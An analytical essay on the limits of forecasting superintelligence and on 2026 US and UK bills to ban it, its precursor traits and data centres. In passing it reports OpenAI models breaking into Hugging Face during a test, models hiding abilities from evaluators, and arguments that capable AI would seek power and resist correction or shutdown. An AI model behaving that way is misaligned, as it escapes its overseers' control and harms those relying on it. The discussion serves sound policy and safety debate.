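Vinge made his claim more modest when other people examined it. In 1998, Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and several disputed the idea that the future would be unknowable. In his reply, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson complained, in a message quoted by Lorrey (1998), that Vinge now seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, because progress could be large and still easy to understand, but Vinge's weaker claim does fall far short of saying that the future is unknowable.

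### What chess shows

Chess supports Vinge's second premise. Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. But a spectator who can't predict a champion program's next move can still be almost certain that it will beat an amateur.

As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the result. Yudkowsky and other contributors to Arbital call this combination Vingean uncertainty. A player with an advantage of 800 Elo points, for example, is favored to win by about a hundred to one. The result is much less certain when the players are close in strength. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by only 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*.

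A person can predict the outcome of a game without predicting the moves that lead to it. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the example of Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only look for the best move, and so makes the same guess for both. The weak player's belief that Kasparov is better shows up instead in the prediction that Kasparov will win.

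Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess machine called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using the same probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is identical for both machines, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play terribly. An unexpected move by Deep Blue probably exploits something the spectator missed, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

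In a simple enough game, even the moves are predictable. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a careful child can do no better than draw, because people already know the best play.

The chess spectator, however, knows what the program is trying to achieve and that the rules limit how it can do so. If two equally strong programs play each other, knowing that both are superb doesn't help to pick the winner. Outside chess, a forecaster may not know what a superhuman machine is trying to achieve, how many rivals it has or what it can do.

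The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to prove Vinge's second premise in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He supposed that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so he concluded that no person could accurately predict its decisions.

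The proof has a gap, because a person can predict a decision without being able to make it. Someone who runs a second copy of a chess program can predict every move of the first (if the program has no random element) and still play chess badly. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by limiting the claim to people without "machine aid". The exception helps little with a superintelligence, because running a copy to see what it will do means switching on a superintelligence.

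Even if the proof worked, it would establish less than the paper's title suggests. It would rule out only precise and consistent prediction of a smarter machine's specific actions, and people can rarely predict one another that well either. Yampolskiy grants that people could still do better than chance. He also describes research by Israeli and Goldenfeld on processes that nobody can predict in detail without running them in full. The large-scale behaviour of some of these processes is still predictable.

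Vinge's problem also applies to an AI system that designs a more intelligent successor. The system has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, just as Deep Blue's programmers had to. In an intelligence explosion, this would happen at every generation.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that nobody can predict the course of history. His argument does not depend on superintelligence. He was arguing against the belief, which he attributed to Marx among others, that history follows laws that let people foretell its stages. His reasons, quoted in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021), were that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because "we cannot know today what we shall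 only know tomorrow". McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from what people then knew about farming and population, but could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the key step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, then nobody knows it yet, but this doesn't prove that there will be any. The article also mentions a looser reply, that people can foresee a discovery in outline, as some did when they predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make one. Both points seem right. Popper's logic proves rather little, and the long record of discoveries that nobody expected supports his conclusion better.

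Popper thought some prediction was possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will happen", from prophecies that Y will happen regardless. Astronomers can make prophecies about eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, whereas society is neither. He also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can change when the conditions behind it do. The population formula that reached infinity in November 2026 is an example of this mistake.

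Popper's argument suggests that the limit on foresight is less abrupt than Vinge's wall. Suppose a forecast about medicine stays useful until researchers have made twenty years' worth of discoveries at today's pace. If machines made discoveries ten times as fast, the forecast would last two years. Foresight would shrink a great deal, but gradually as research sped up, with no sudden break when the first superhuman mind appeared. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson likewise saw no sharp horizon and thought our view of the future fades with distance, as it always has. The limit also applies to the machines, because Popper held that no predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results.

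People might be unable to understand a strongly superhuman machine's discoveries even after it explained them, which would add a difficulty that Popper's argument doesn't cover. Vinge compared humans in that position to goldfish. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, while people can, so they might understand a patient enough explanation. Neither had a decisive argument. But people can predict some effects of a discovery without understanding it, as when they predict that patients will buy a medicine without knowing how it works.

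### What may stay predictable

The laws of physics are the safest basis for predicting a world dominated by AI. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to say that nobody could make useful predictions about such a world, since people can at least use physics to exclude some possibilities. No chemist, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Physics also limits what a superintelligence can foresee. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. The uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold at every bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. A measurement a thousand times finer, if possible, would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

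These limits still allow a wide range of outcomes. Knowing that nothing can travel faster than light doesn't help forecast employment in 2040. Present physics may also be incomplete, as the physics of every earlier century was. And a machine may be able to control something it can't predict, for example by catching a pinball whose path it can't calculate.

Economics gives more interesting predictions but needs stronger assumptions. Hanson reasoned from competition and selection. For example, if anyone can copy a software worker for the price of the computing it uses, rival owners will push its wages down towards that price, however brilliant it is. Finney (1998) suggested that this kind of reasoning could still work despite the gap in intelligence, much as ants can successfully predict some human behaviour. Its weakness is that it assumes competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a comment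 Yampolskiy quotes, agreed that economic rationality would make competing superintelligences partly predictable, but suspected there might be only one.

One attempt to predict how machines smarter than people would behave starts from the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any aim. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design. He expected goal-seeking systems to have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, whatever their goals were. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word "drives" because most people pay their taxes as a means to other goals, and we don't say they have a drive to fill in tax returns.

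Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue. If its designers succeeded in giving it a known goal, forecasters can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may have kept that person's motives. If neither applies, forecasters can ask which subgoals would help with a wide range of goals. This third method works better as the machine gets more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. Vinge argued instead that greater intelligence makes the machine harder to predict.

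A forecast can work without knowing an agent's goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, where the first leads to a single outcome and the second lets it choose among three others. If the agent's goals are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the second door three times in four. Having more options is useful for most goals, though not all.

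In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list by asking what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that such an agent leans towards keeping its desires, having more choices later and leaving less to chance, but has no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. He also pointed out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with most of what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time. Similarly, a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first.

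Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that it matters how much power machines would seek. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly any seek permanent control over humanity, because they care about other things as well. To predict a catastrophe, someone would have to show that many kinds of machine would go as far as seeking permanent control, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not show this.

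In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two sides. He proved that power, suitably defined, is a useful subgoal for agents with random goals, but also that no definition of this kind can rank every pair of options. For example, whether a newspaper or a shipping fleet gives its owner more power depends on what the owner wants to do. The ranking becomes clearer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would help with nearly any goal. The subgoals argument therefore gives its best forecasts in that situation, which is also the one people have most reason to avoid.

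All of this assumes that an AI's desires are random, but developers do not choose them at random. Gallow grants the assumption only for the sake of argument, noting that a system trained for a task may well want to do that task. Still, Omohundro's idea has some support from real systems. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, apparently for help with a test, were pursuing roughly the kind of subgoal he described. One incident doesn't show how common such behaviour will be, but it does make it hard to claim that nobody could have predicted it.

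### Paths, outcomes and values

Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify what they cannot predict. A chess spectator can predict that a much stronger player will win without knowing which moves that player will make. Similarly, someone watching a superintelligence with known aims and no equal could predict the outcome without knowing how the superintelligence would bring it about.

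Even when people can predict what a machine will achieve, how it does so can matter a great deal to those affected. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks the system has given tumours to every living person, because this is the fastest way to run the trials. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the cure without foreseeing the tumours. Thorstad replies that such a machine would probably understand what people meant. He put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused at once and gave sensible moral reasons. Its response is good evidence that it understood the objection, but weaker evidence of what a system would do if it were able to carry out the plan.

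The outcome can be uncertain even when the aim is known. Several superintelligences may have different aims, or the aim may be as vague as "make the world better", Yampolskiy's example. The aim may also be physically impossible to achieve.

The machine's values are the most serious of these unknowns. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that forecasters could narrow the possible futures to a fairly small number by asking what the most influential people would value when the first superintelligence was built. That works only if the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intended. If they fail, forecasters can rely on little except the physical limits and the disputed subgoals. Arbital compares this to finding a huge alien machine. People could infer from its pipes and superconducting cables that somebody very capable had built it to move energy efficiently, but they couldn't tell what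 the energy was for.

So Vinge's conclusion does not follow from his premises as they stand. Superhuman minds would make many forecasts fail, especially forecasts of methods and inventions. How many other forecasts would fail depends on whether people knew what those minds were trying to do, and that depends at least as much on how the minds were engineered as on how intelligent they were.

### The record of dated forecasts

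Forecasts of when superhuman machines will arrive have a mixed record. Good's date of 2000 passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Some AI researchers were also too optimistic about chess. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would defeat him by 1978, and he won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 with a score of 4.5 to 1.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. A computer did beat the world champion in 1997, later than the optimists had expected.

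Leading researchers now give dates only a few years away. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In November, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported a provisional estimate by Legg, another DeepMind co-founder. The term "minimal AGI" suggests a lower bar than Hassabis's.

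| Forecaster | Event | Date | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Still open |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Still open |
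| Legg, 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 | Still open |

These forecasts are about different events, so one may be right and another wrong. The range Vinge gave in 1993 could still be correct if Hassabis is right and the step from AGI to superintelligence is as short as Vinge expected. Hassabis and Legg give similar dates, but this is weak confirmation because they work at the same company and presumably see much of the same research.

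Some forecasts are too vague to score. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom defended giving a "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years, which is compatible with almost any outcome. Vinge was more careful than most to describe alternatives. In September 1998 he ranked a very sudden take-off as the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

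Vinge's 1993 paper also predicted that, on the way to the singularity, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work until there was true technological unemployment. Machines have started to do higher-level work, but the 2026 survey of executives showed little resulting unemployment so far.

None of this tests whether people can predict what happens after a superhuman machine arrives, because every date in the table concerns the world before then. Until that point, people still design the chips, set the budgets and run the companies, and forecasters understand people tolerably well. If such a machine arrives in 2029, Vinge will have been right about the date, but that won't make the opaque wall any more likely. Good's failed forecast isn't evidence for the wall either, because he misjudged ordinary engineers and computers.

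Only fields where machines have already overtaken people can show whether prediction still works afterward. Chess has been one for nearly thirty years. Someone who predicted in 1997 that programs would keep winning and that people would keep playing one another would have been right about both. But chess programs make no decisions outside the game, which makes chess an especially easy case to forecast.

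## What a ban would forbid

A legislature can ban a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict, but it has to describe the machine well enough for developers to know when work on it becomes a crime. That is hard when people disagree about whether one exists yet. So the bills proposed in 2026 also cover things that do exist, such as the abilities of current models and the buildings where companies train them.

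### Bans, pauses and licences

A ban forbids something indefinitely or until stated conditions are met, a pause forbids it for a time, and a licence permits it case by case. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes two open letters that show how a pause differs from a ban. In the first, from March 2023, more than 1,000 people asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The later letter asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely.

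The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, another Senate bill, would work more like a licence. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme, and anyone who did would pay at least $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require companies to get permission, but it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down a particular model it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

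People who want a ban on superintelligence do not necessarily want a pause. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, a non-profit that drafts bans for legislators, wants other AI development to continue. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing down would do nothing about the danger. He is right that a delay by itself would only postpone the danger, but it would help if researchers used the time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

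The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a ban, a pause and a licence. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Its main parts are:

- **A ban.** Nobody may develop or deploy a superintelligence, or a system with any of several listed "precursor" traits.
- **A pause.** Advanced AI development stops until a new federal regulator is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models.
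- **A licence.** After that, companies submit their plans before development and need final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Under this penalty, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent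 AI* (2026) reports, a company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and stop doing business for good.

The bill would also make it United States policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements.

The ban, which its sponsors call permanent, has no end date, but any later Congress could repeal it. The pause has no end date either. If Congress passed the bill and then failed to fund the department, nobody would write the rules and the pause would become a ban on advanced AI.

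### A finished superintelligence

The most obvious target of a ban is superintelligence itself. The sponsors described superintelligence differently in their summary of 3 September and in the release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
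| Range | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Systems that fall short | Covered if someone could easily modify them to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Separate test of danger | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Can destroy or disempower humanity |

The early wording would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence, because it covers systems that only match people. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, a law with the early wording would have made the model illegal on the day it came out.

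The later wording covers fewer systems. Suppose a test divides human ability into 100 domains, and a model is better than people in 45, equal to them in 20 and worse in 35. The early wording covers this model because it matches or exceeds people in 65 domains, which is plausibly a broad range. The later wording does not, because the model exceeds people in only 45 domains, which is not most of them.

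Neither version specifies which people to compare the model with, or how to count the domains. Today's best models may already outperform an average adult in most subjects that people study from books. If the standard is a good professional, Epoch's finding that no model did its employees' work well enough suggests that today's models would be legal. The answer could also depend on whether mathematics counts as one domain or twenty.

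On the day of the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the proposal naive about how complicated it is to measure AI (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He also feared that it would let authoritarians manipulate the rules. A government that chose the tests could presumably choose ones that a company it disliked would fail.

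The early summary's clause about easy modification could also outlaw an open-weight model that was legal when it was released. If somebody found a cheap way to make the model much more capable, the original and every downloaded copy would become illegal, even though they had not changed.

Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, a test that doesn't require comparing AI with people. ControlAI drafted a British bill that relies entirely on a test of this kind, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its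 Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost identical words from the bill that Sobel introduced.

This definition does not mention intelligence. A program that surpassed every mathematician but could do nothing else would be legal. A fairly simple computer virus that could paralyse the police might count as a superintelligence, because the draft defines AI to include any system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. The definition describes what people fear better than a comparison with human ability does, but it is harder to test, because the only conclusive proof that a system could overpower a government would be for it to do so.

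A ban on finished superintelligence also applies very late. By the time tests show what a model can do, the forbidden system is already running on its developer's computers. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for the system's destruction, though that may no longer be possible. The prospect of prison might deter developers from getting close to building one.

A ban on superintelligence would forbid little harmless work if it defined the term strictly. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objected to the Sanders–Casar bill, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Systems well short of superintelligence could provide those benefits, so the objection is stronger against the bill's pause and its list of traits than against a strictly defined ban.

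### Dangerous traits

The bill's list of precursor traits is meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Del Schlangen's article of 19 November 2026 in the libertarian magazine Reason. It lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call names three more: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

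One trait would be enough to make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even inside the company that made it. The ban on possession seems to cover anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits.

Some of these traits are much easier to test for than superintelligence. Before a company sells a model, an evaluator can test whether the model can break into a practice network, so a violation of the ban can be found before it causes harm. Testing fails if the model hides its ability, or if the test itself gets out of control, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

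Deception is harder to define. A model that can play poker well or write a convincing con artist has some capacity to deceive, whether or not it lies to its users. Read literally, a ban on that capacity could cover nearly every chatbot. A ban on models that actually deceive their users would be narrower, but regulators would have to observe the deception first, perhaps after it had done damage.

The same abilities often have good uses. Security engineers break into systems to find the holes before criminals do. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. A ban on the ability would prevent both, while a licence could allow a vaccine laboratory to use such a system under supervision.

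Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. In their release of 23 September, the sponsors said that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' account the leading companies' current models would be illegal. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, which makes it riskier for developers to guess wrong about a vague term.

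He is right about the effect, but the sponsors may have intended it. In the release, Casar promised that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities would make little sense if no existing model had them. But removing them may be very hard. A model that is good at finding mistakes in software is, for the same reason, good at finding ways to attack it. A developer who completely removed the model's ability to find attacks would probably lose much of its ability to find mistakes.

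The sponsors have responded to criticism that they are going too far, though mostly without discussing the bill's wording. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Sanders, accused of alarmism, said he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be asleep at the wheel, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors argued in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, that they were holding companies to their own promises. Anthropic, for example, had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards.

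A developer could not tell from any of this which current models would stay legal. A better defence of the list would be that any rule meant to work before superintelligence arrives has to restrict systems that are not superintelligent, some of which will already be on sale.

ControlAI's British draft deals with existing models differently. It requires the government to list four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. Having the skill would not by itself make a model illegal, but working to improve it materially would be an offence. Developers would also have to take precautions against improving it by accident, such as filtering their training data and not rewarding the skill during training.

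So a company could keep selling a model that is already good at hacking, as long as it didn't make the next one better at it. This avoids most of Schlangen's objection. But the restriction could become very broad, because the precautions must also cover abilities likely to improve a listed skill indirectly, such as ordinary programming. An AI agent that learned to run a profitable online shop might also be improving at acquiring money. To limit this, the draft requires ministers to explain to Parliament why each precaution is needed and why the rules go no further than the threat requires, and to review those reasons at least every six months.

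### Recursive self-improvement

Early in November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the new Congress and might win Republican support, as Reason reported. He wanted the restriction to last until people had better control of the situation.

Such a ban would directly limit the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, because research effort could again grow only as fast as companies hired people. People might still build superintelligence by themselves, but it would probably take them longer.

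When asked on the podcast how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders. Schlangen found that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A court would have to rely on the first precursor trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Common Dreams, reporting Casar's remarks in September, described the target more narrowly as AI models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

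The choice between these descriptions would greatly affect what a ban forbids today. According to an editorial in the Lebanese outlet Ya Libnan, *When the creators of Artificial Intelligence ask for time* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of May 2026, with people directing and reviewing the work. The editorial also cites OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet. A ban on self-improvement without human input would therefore forbid nothing that OpenAI says is happening, while a ban on AI that greatly accelerates research might forbid the way Anthropic normally works.

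It is also unclear how much acceleration counts as great. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models had been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's part in the research. He thinks people could argue about whether a doubling is enough, but points out that the bill doesn't qualify the word "automate" in this way.

ControlAI's draft forbids work aimed at enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research "with material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it sets or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. For example, a researcher could ask a model for twenty ideas, choose three and let the model test them. If the model chose the three itself and started work without approval, the company might be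 breaking the law.

The draft's definition of autonomous research is probably the clearest definition in any of these proposals, but a company could evade it by having one employee approve a thousand research plans a day without reading them. The draft's definition of the precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and legislators could easily add the same words to the definition of autonomous research.

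An inspector could detect a breach before a superintelligence was finished, because company records show which system proposed an experiment and who approved it. Outsiders would see very little, since a company can use AI in its own laboratory for months without releasing a product. Enforcement would therefore depend on inspections and on employees reporting what they knew.

The draft's list of restricted research would also cover some safety work. The list includes developing methods of evaluating AI, so a system that invented its own tests for hidden deception in other models could be illegal. TasteVal, the test in which models design AI experiments, might also be illegal, since no person approves each experiment. A regulator would want such tests to find out how close AI was to doing research alone, so the law would need an exception for them.

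Under the draft, individuals who carried out forbidden AI research could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if they carried on. The court would also confiscate the relevant models, code and hardware, and would normally have to order their destruction.

### Chips and data centres

Data centres are much easier to define than AI abilities. Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), introduced on 25 March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts.

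If each AI chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 20 megawatts will run 10,000 chips. The power limit is high enough to leave out an ordinary office's computers. But the bill does not define "at scale", so the owner of a smaller site could not be sure of being exempt. The second part of the definition doesn't require any AI, so it would cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used only for weather forecasting.

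Breaches would be easy to detect long before a new data centre could train a dangerous model, because builders need land, permits and a very large electricity supply. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy inspect sites, demand documents and make future permits depend on compliance. The quarterly reports it requires are less useful for detecting breaches. They must cover water, noise, wages and greenhouse gases, among other things, but do not have to record how many chips a site has or what models it trains.

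The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release and protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI. New data centres would also have to create union jobs, avoid raising consumers' electricity bills and avoid harming the environment, and affected communities would need the power to reject them. The laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. This fits the definition of a ban until stated conditions are met, though many people would call it a pause. Several of the conditions have nothing to do with superintelligence.

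S. 4214 would pause the construction of data centres, but it would not forbid anyone to build a superintelligence. Companies could keep using the data centres they already had. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the same chips could do nine times as much after two years. Progress might well slow without new chips, but a moratorium on construction only makes superintelligence harder to reach. It would also hold back nearly every harmless use of AI, since the same data centres serve hospitals, schools and chatbots.

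The bill forbids exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to resemble the whole American set, including the parts about workers and electricity bills. Few countries, if any, would qualify soon. A narrower bill aimed at superintelligence could allow exports to countries with a similar law on that subject alone.

ControlAI's draft would monitor computing power instead of freezing its growth. Large suppliers would have to record who their customers were, how much computing power each one received and, as far as they knew, what it was for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the ban would have to report that customer. These rules would not restrict most users, but they would work only if suppliers could tell a forbidden project from a legal one. A compute threshold could help suppliers do this by singling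 out the largest training runs.

### Research

A ban could also cover research that might lead to superintelligence, even if it does not involve training a large model. The case for this is that a discovery might remove the need for specialised chips. Rules about data centres would then prevent little, and inspectors would have to search for ordinary computers.

Nobody can list the dangerous discoveries in advance because, as Popper argued, we cannot predict future knowledge. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper about machine translation. A regulator who read the paper then would have had little reason to block the work. A rule strict enough to block it would also have blocked much useful computer science.

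As new concerns arise, ControlAI's draft would let ministers, with Parliament's approval, restrict any scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Someone whose work is deliberately designed to bring superintelligence closer could not argue in defence that it was meant to do good or was part of research for another purpose. Individuals would have a defence if they could show, among other things, that they did not intend to bring superintelligence closer and could not reasonably have known where the work might lead. This would probably protect a mathematician whose theorem turned out to be useful for building superintelligence years later.

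A ban on research would apply long before any harm occurred, but breaches would be difficult to detect. A person can work out a new training method on paper, and once it is published, a court cannot undo the spread of that knowledge. Restrictions are more practical when the research needs large experiments, because those require chips that inspectors can count. Small experiments and pure theory would be very hard to police without monitoring thousands of researchers who were doing nothing wrong.

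### A ban or a strict licence

Marcus overstated the Sanders–Casar proposal somewhat when he described it as a ban on all research into superhuman AI, since studying how to control a superintelligence is not developing one. His other complaint is harder to answer. He argued that a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind. The sponsors' summary included a policy of seeking international agreements, but the US ban would take effect whether or not any were reached.

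Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and wants a federal AI agency. After the pause he would prefer a rule like one suggested by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Developers could continue with narrow tools and with systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that people could control them.

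This is a licence with the burden of proof on the developer. If no developer could provide the proof, the licence would forbid as much as a ban does. Marcus argues that it would give companies a standard to meet and therefore a reason to invest in meeting it, whereas only an act of Congress could lift the Sanders–Casar ban. People who expect the companies to pressure the agency may see the need for an act of Congress as an advantage of the ban.

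Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reason to reject self-regulation, but it supports a compulsory licence just as well as a ban.

Aguirre's wording is also hard to define, because somebody has to measure generality and autonomy and decide where the frontier is. But vague wording does less harm in a licensing scheme than in a ban, because a developer who is unsure whether a system needs permission can apply for it. Under the Sanders–Casar ban, a developer who is unsure whether a system counts as a superintelligence would have to abandon it or risk twenty years in prison.

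## The case for a ban and the case against it

The best-known case for a ban is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that building a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction, in a passage quoted by *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Many supporters of a ban believe something weaker, which runs roughly like this:

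1. A superintelligence may escape the control of the people who built it.
2. If it does, they will never get control back.
3. Nobody yet knows how to prevent this.
4. Waiting until somebody does know costs less than going ahead.
5. So governments should forbid superintelligence until then.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the builders could always switch the machine off, they could learn from their mistakes, and if they already knew how to control it, a safety standard would be enough.

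### Why the builders might lose control

MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same position, relies partly on the argument from useful subgoals, which Gallow and Thorstad have criticised. According to this argument, a machine able to finish long, difficult projects must keep going despite obstacles, including people who try to correct it or switch it off.

MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably choose a model's objective. They can reward a model for behaving well during training, but good behaviour does not reveal which goal produced it. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and one result was a taste for sugar and fat, which served people well until junk food became available.

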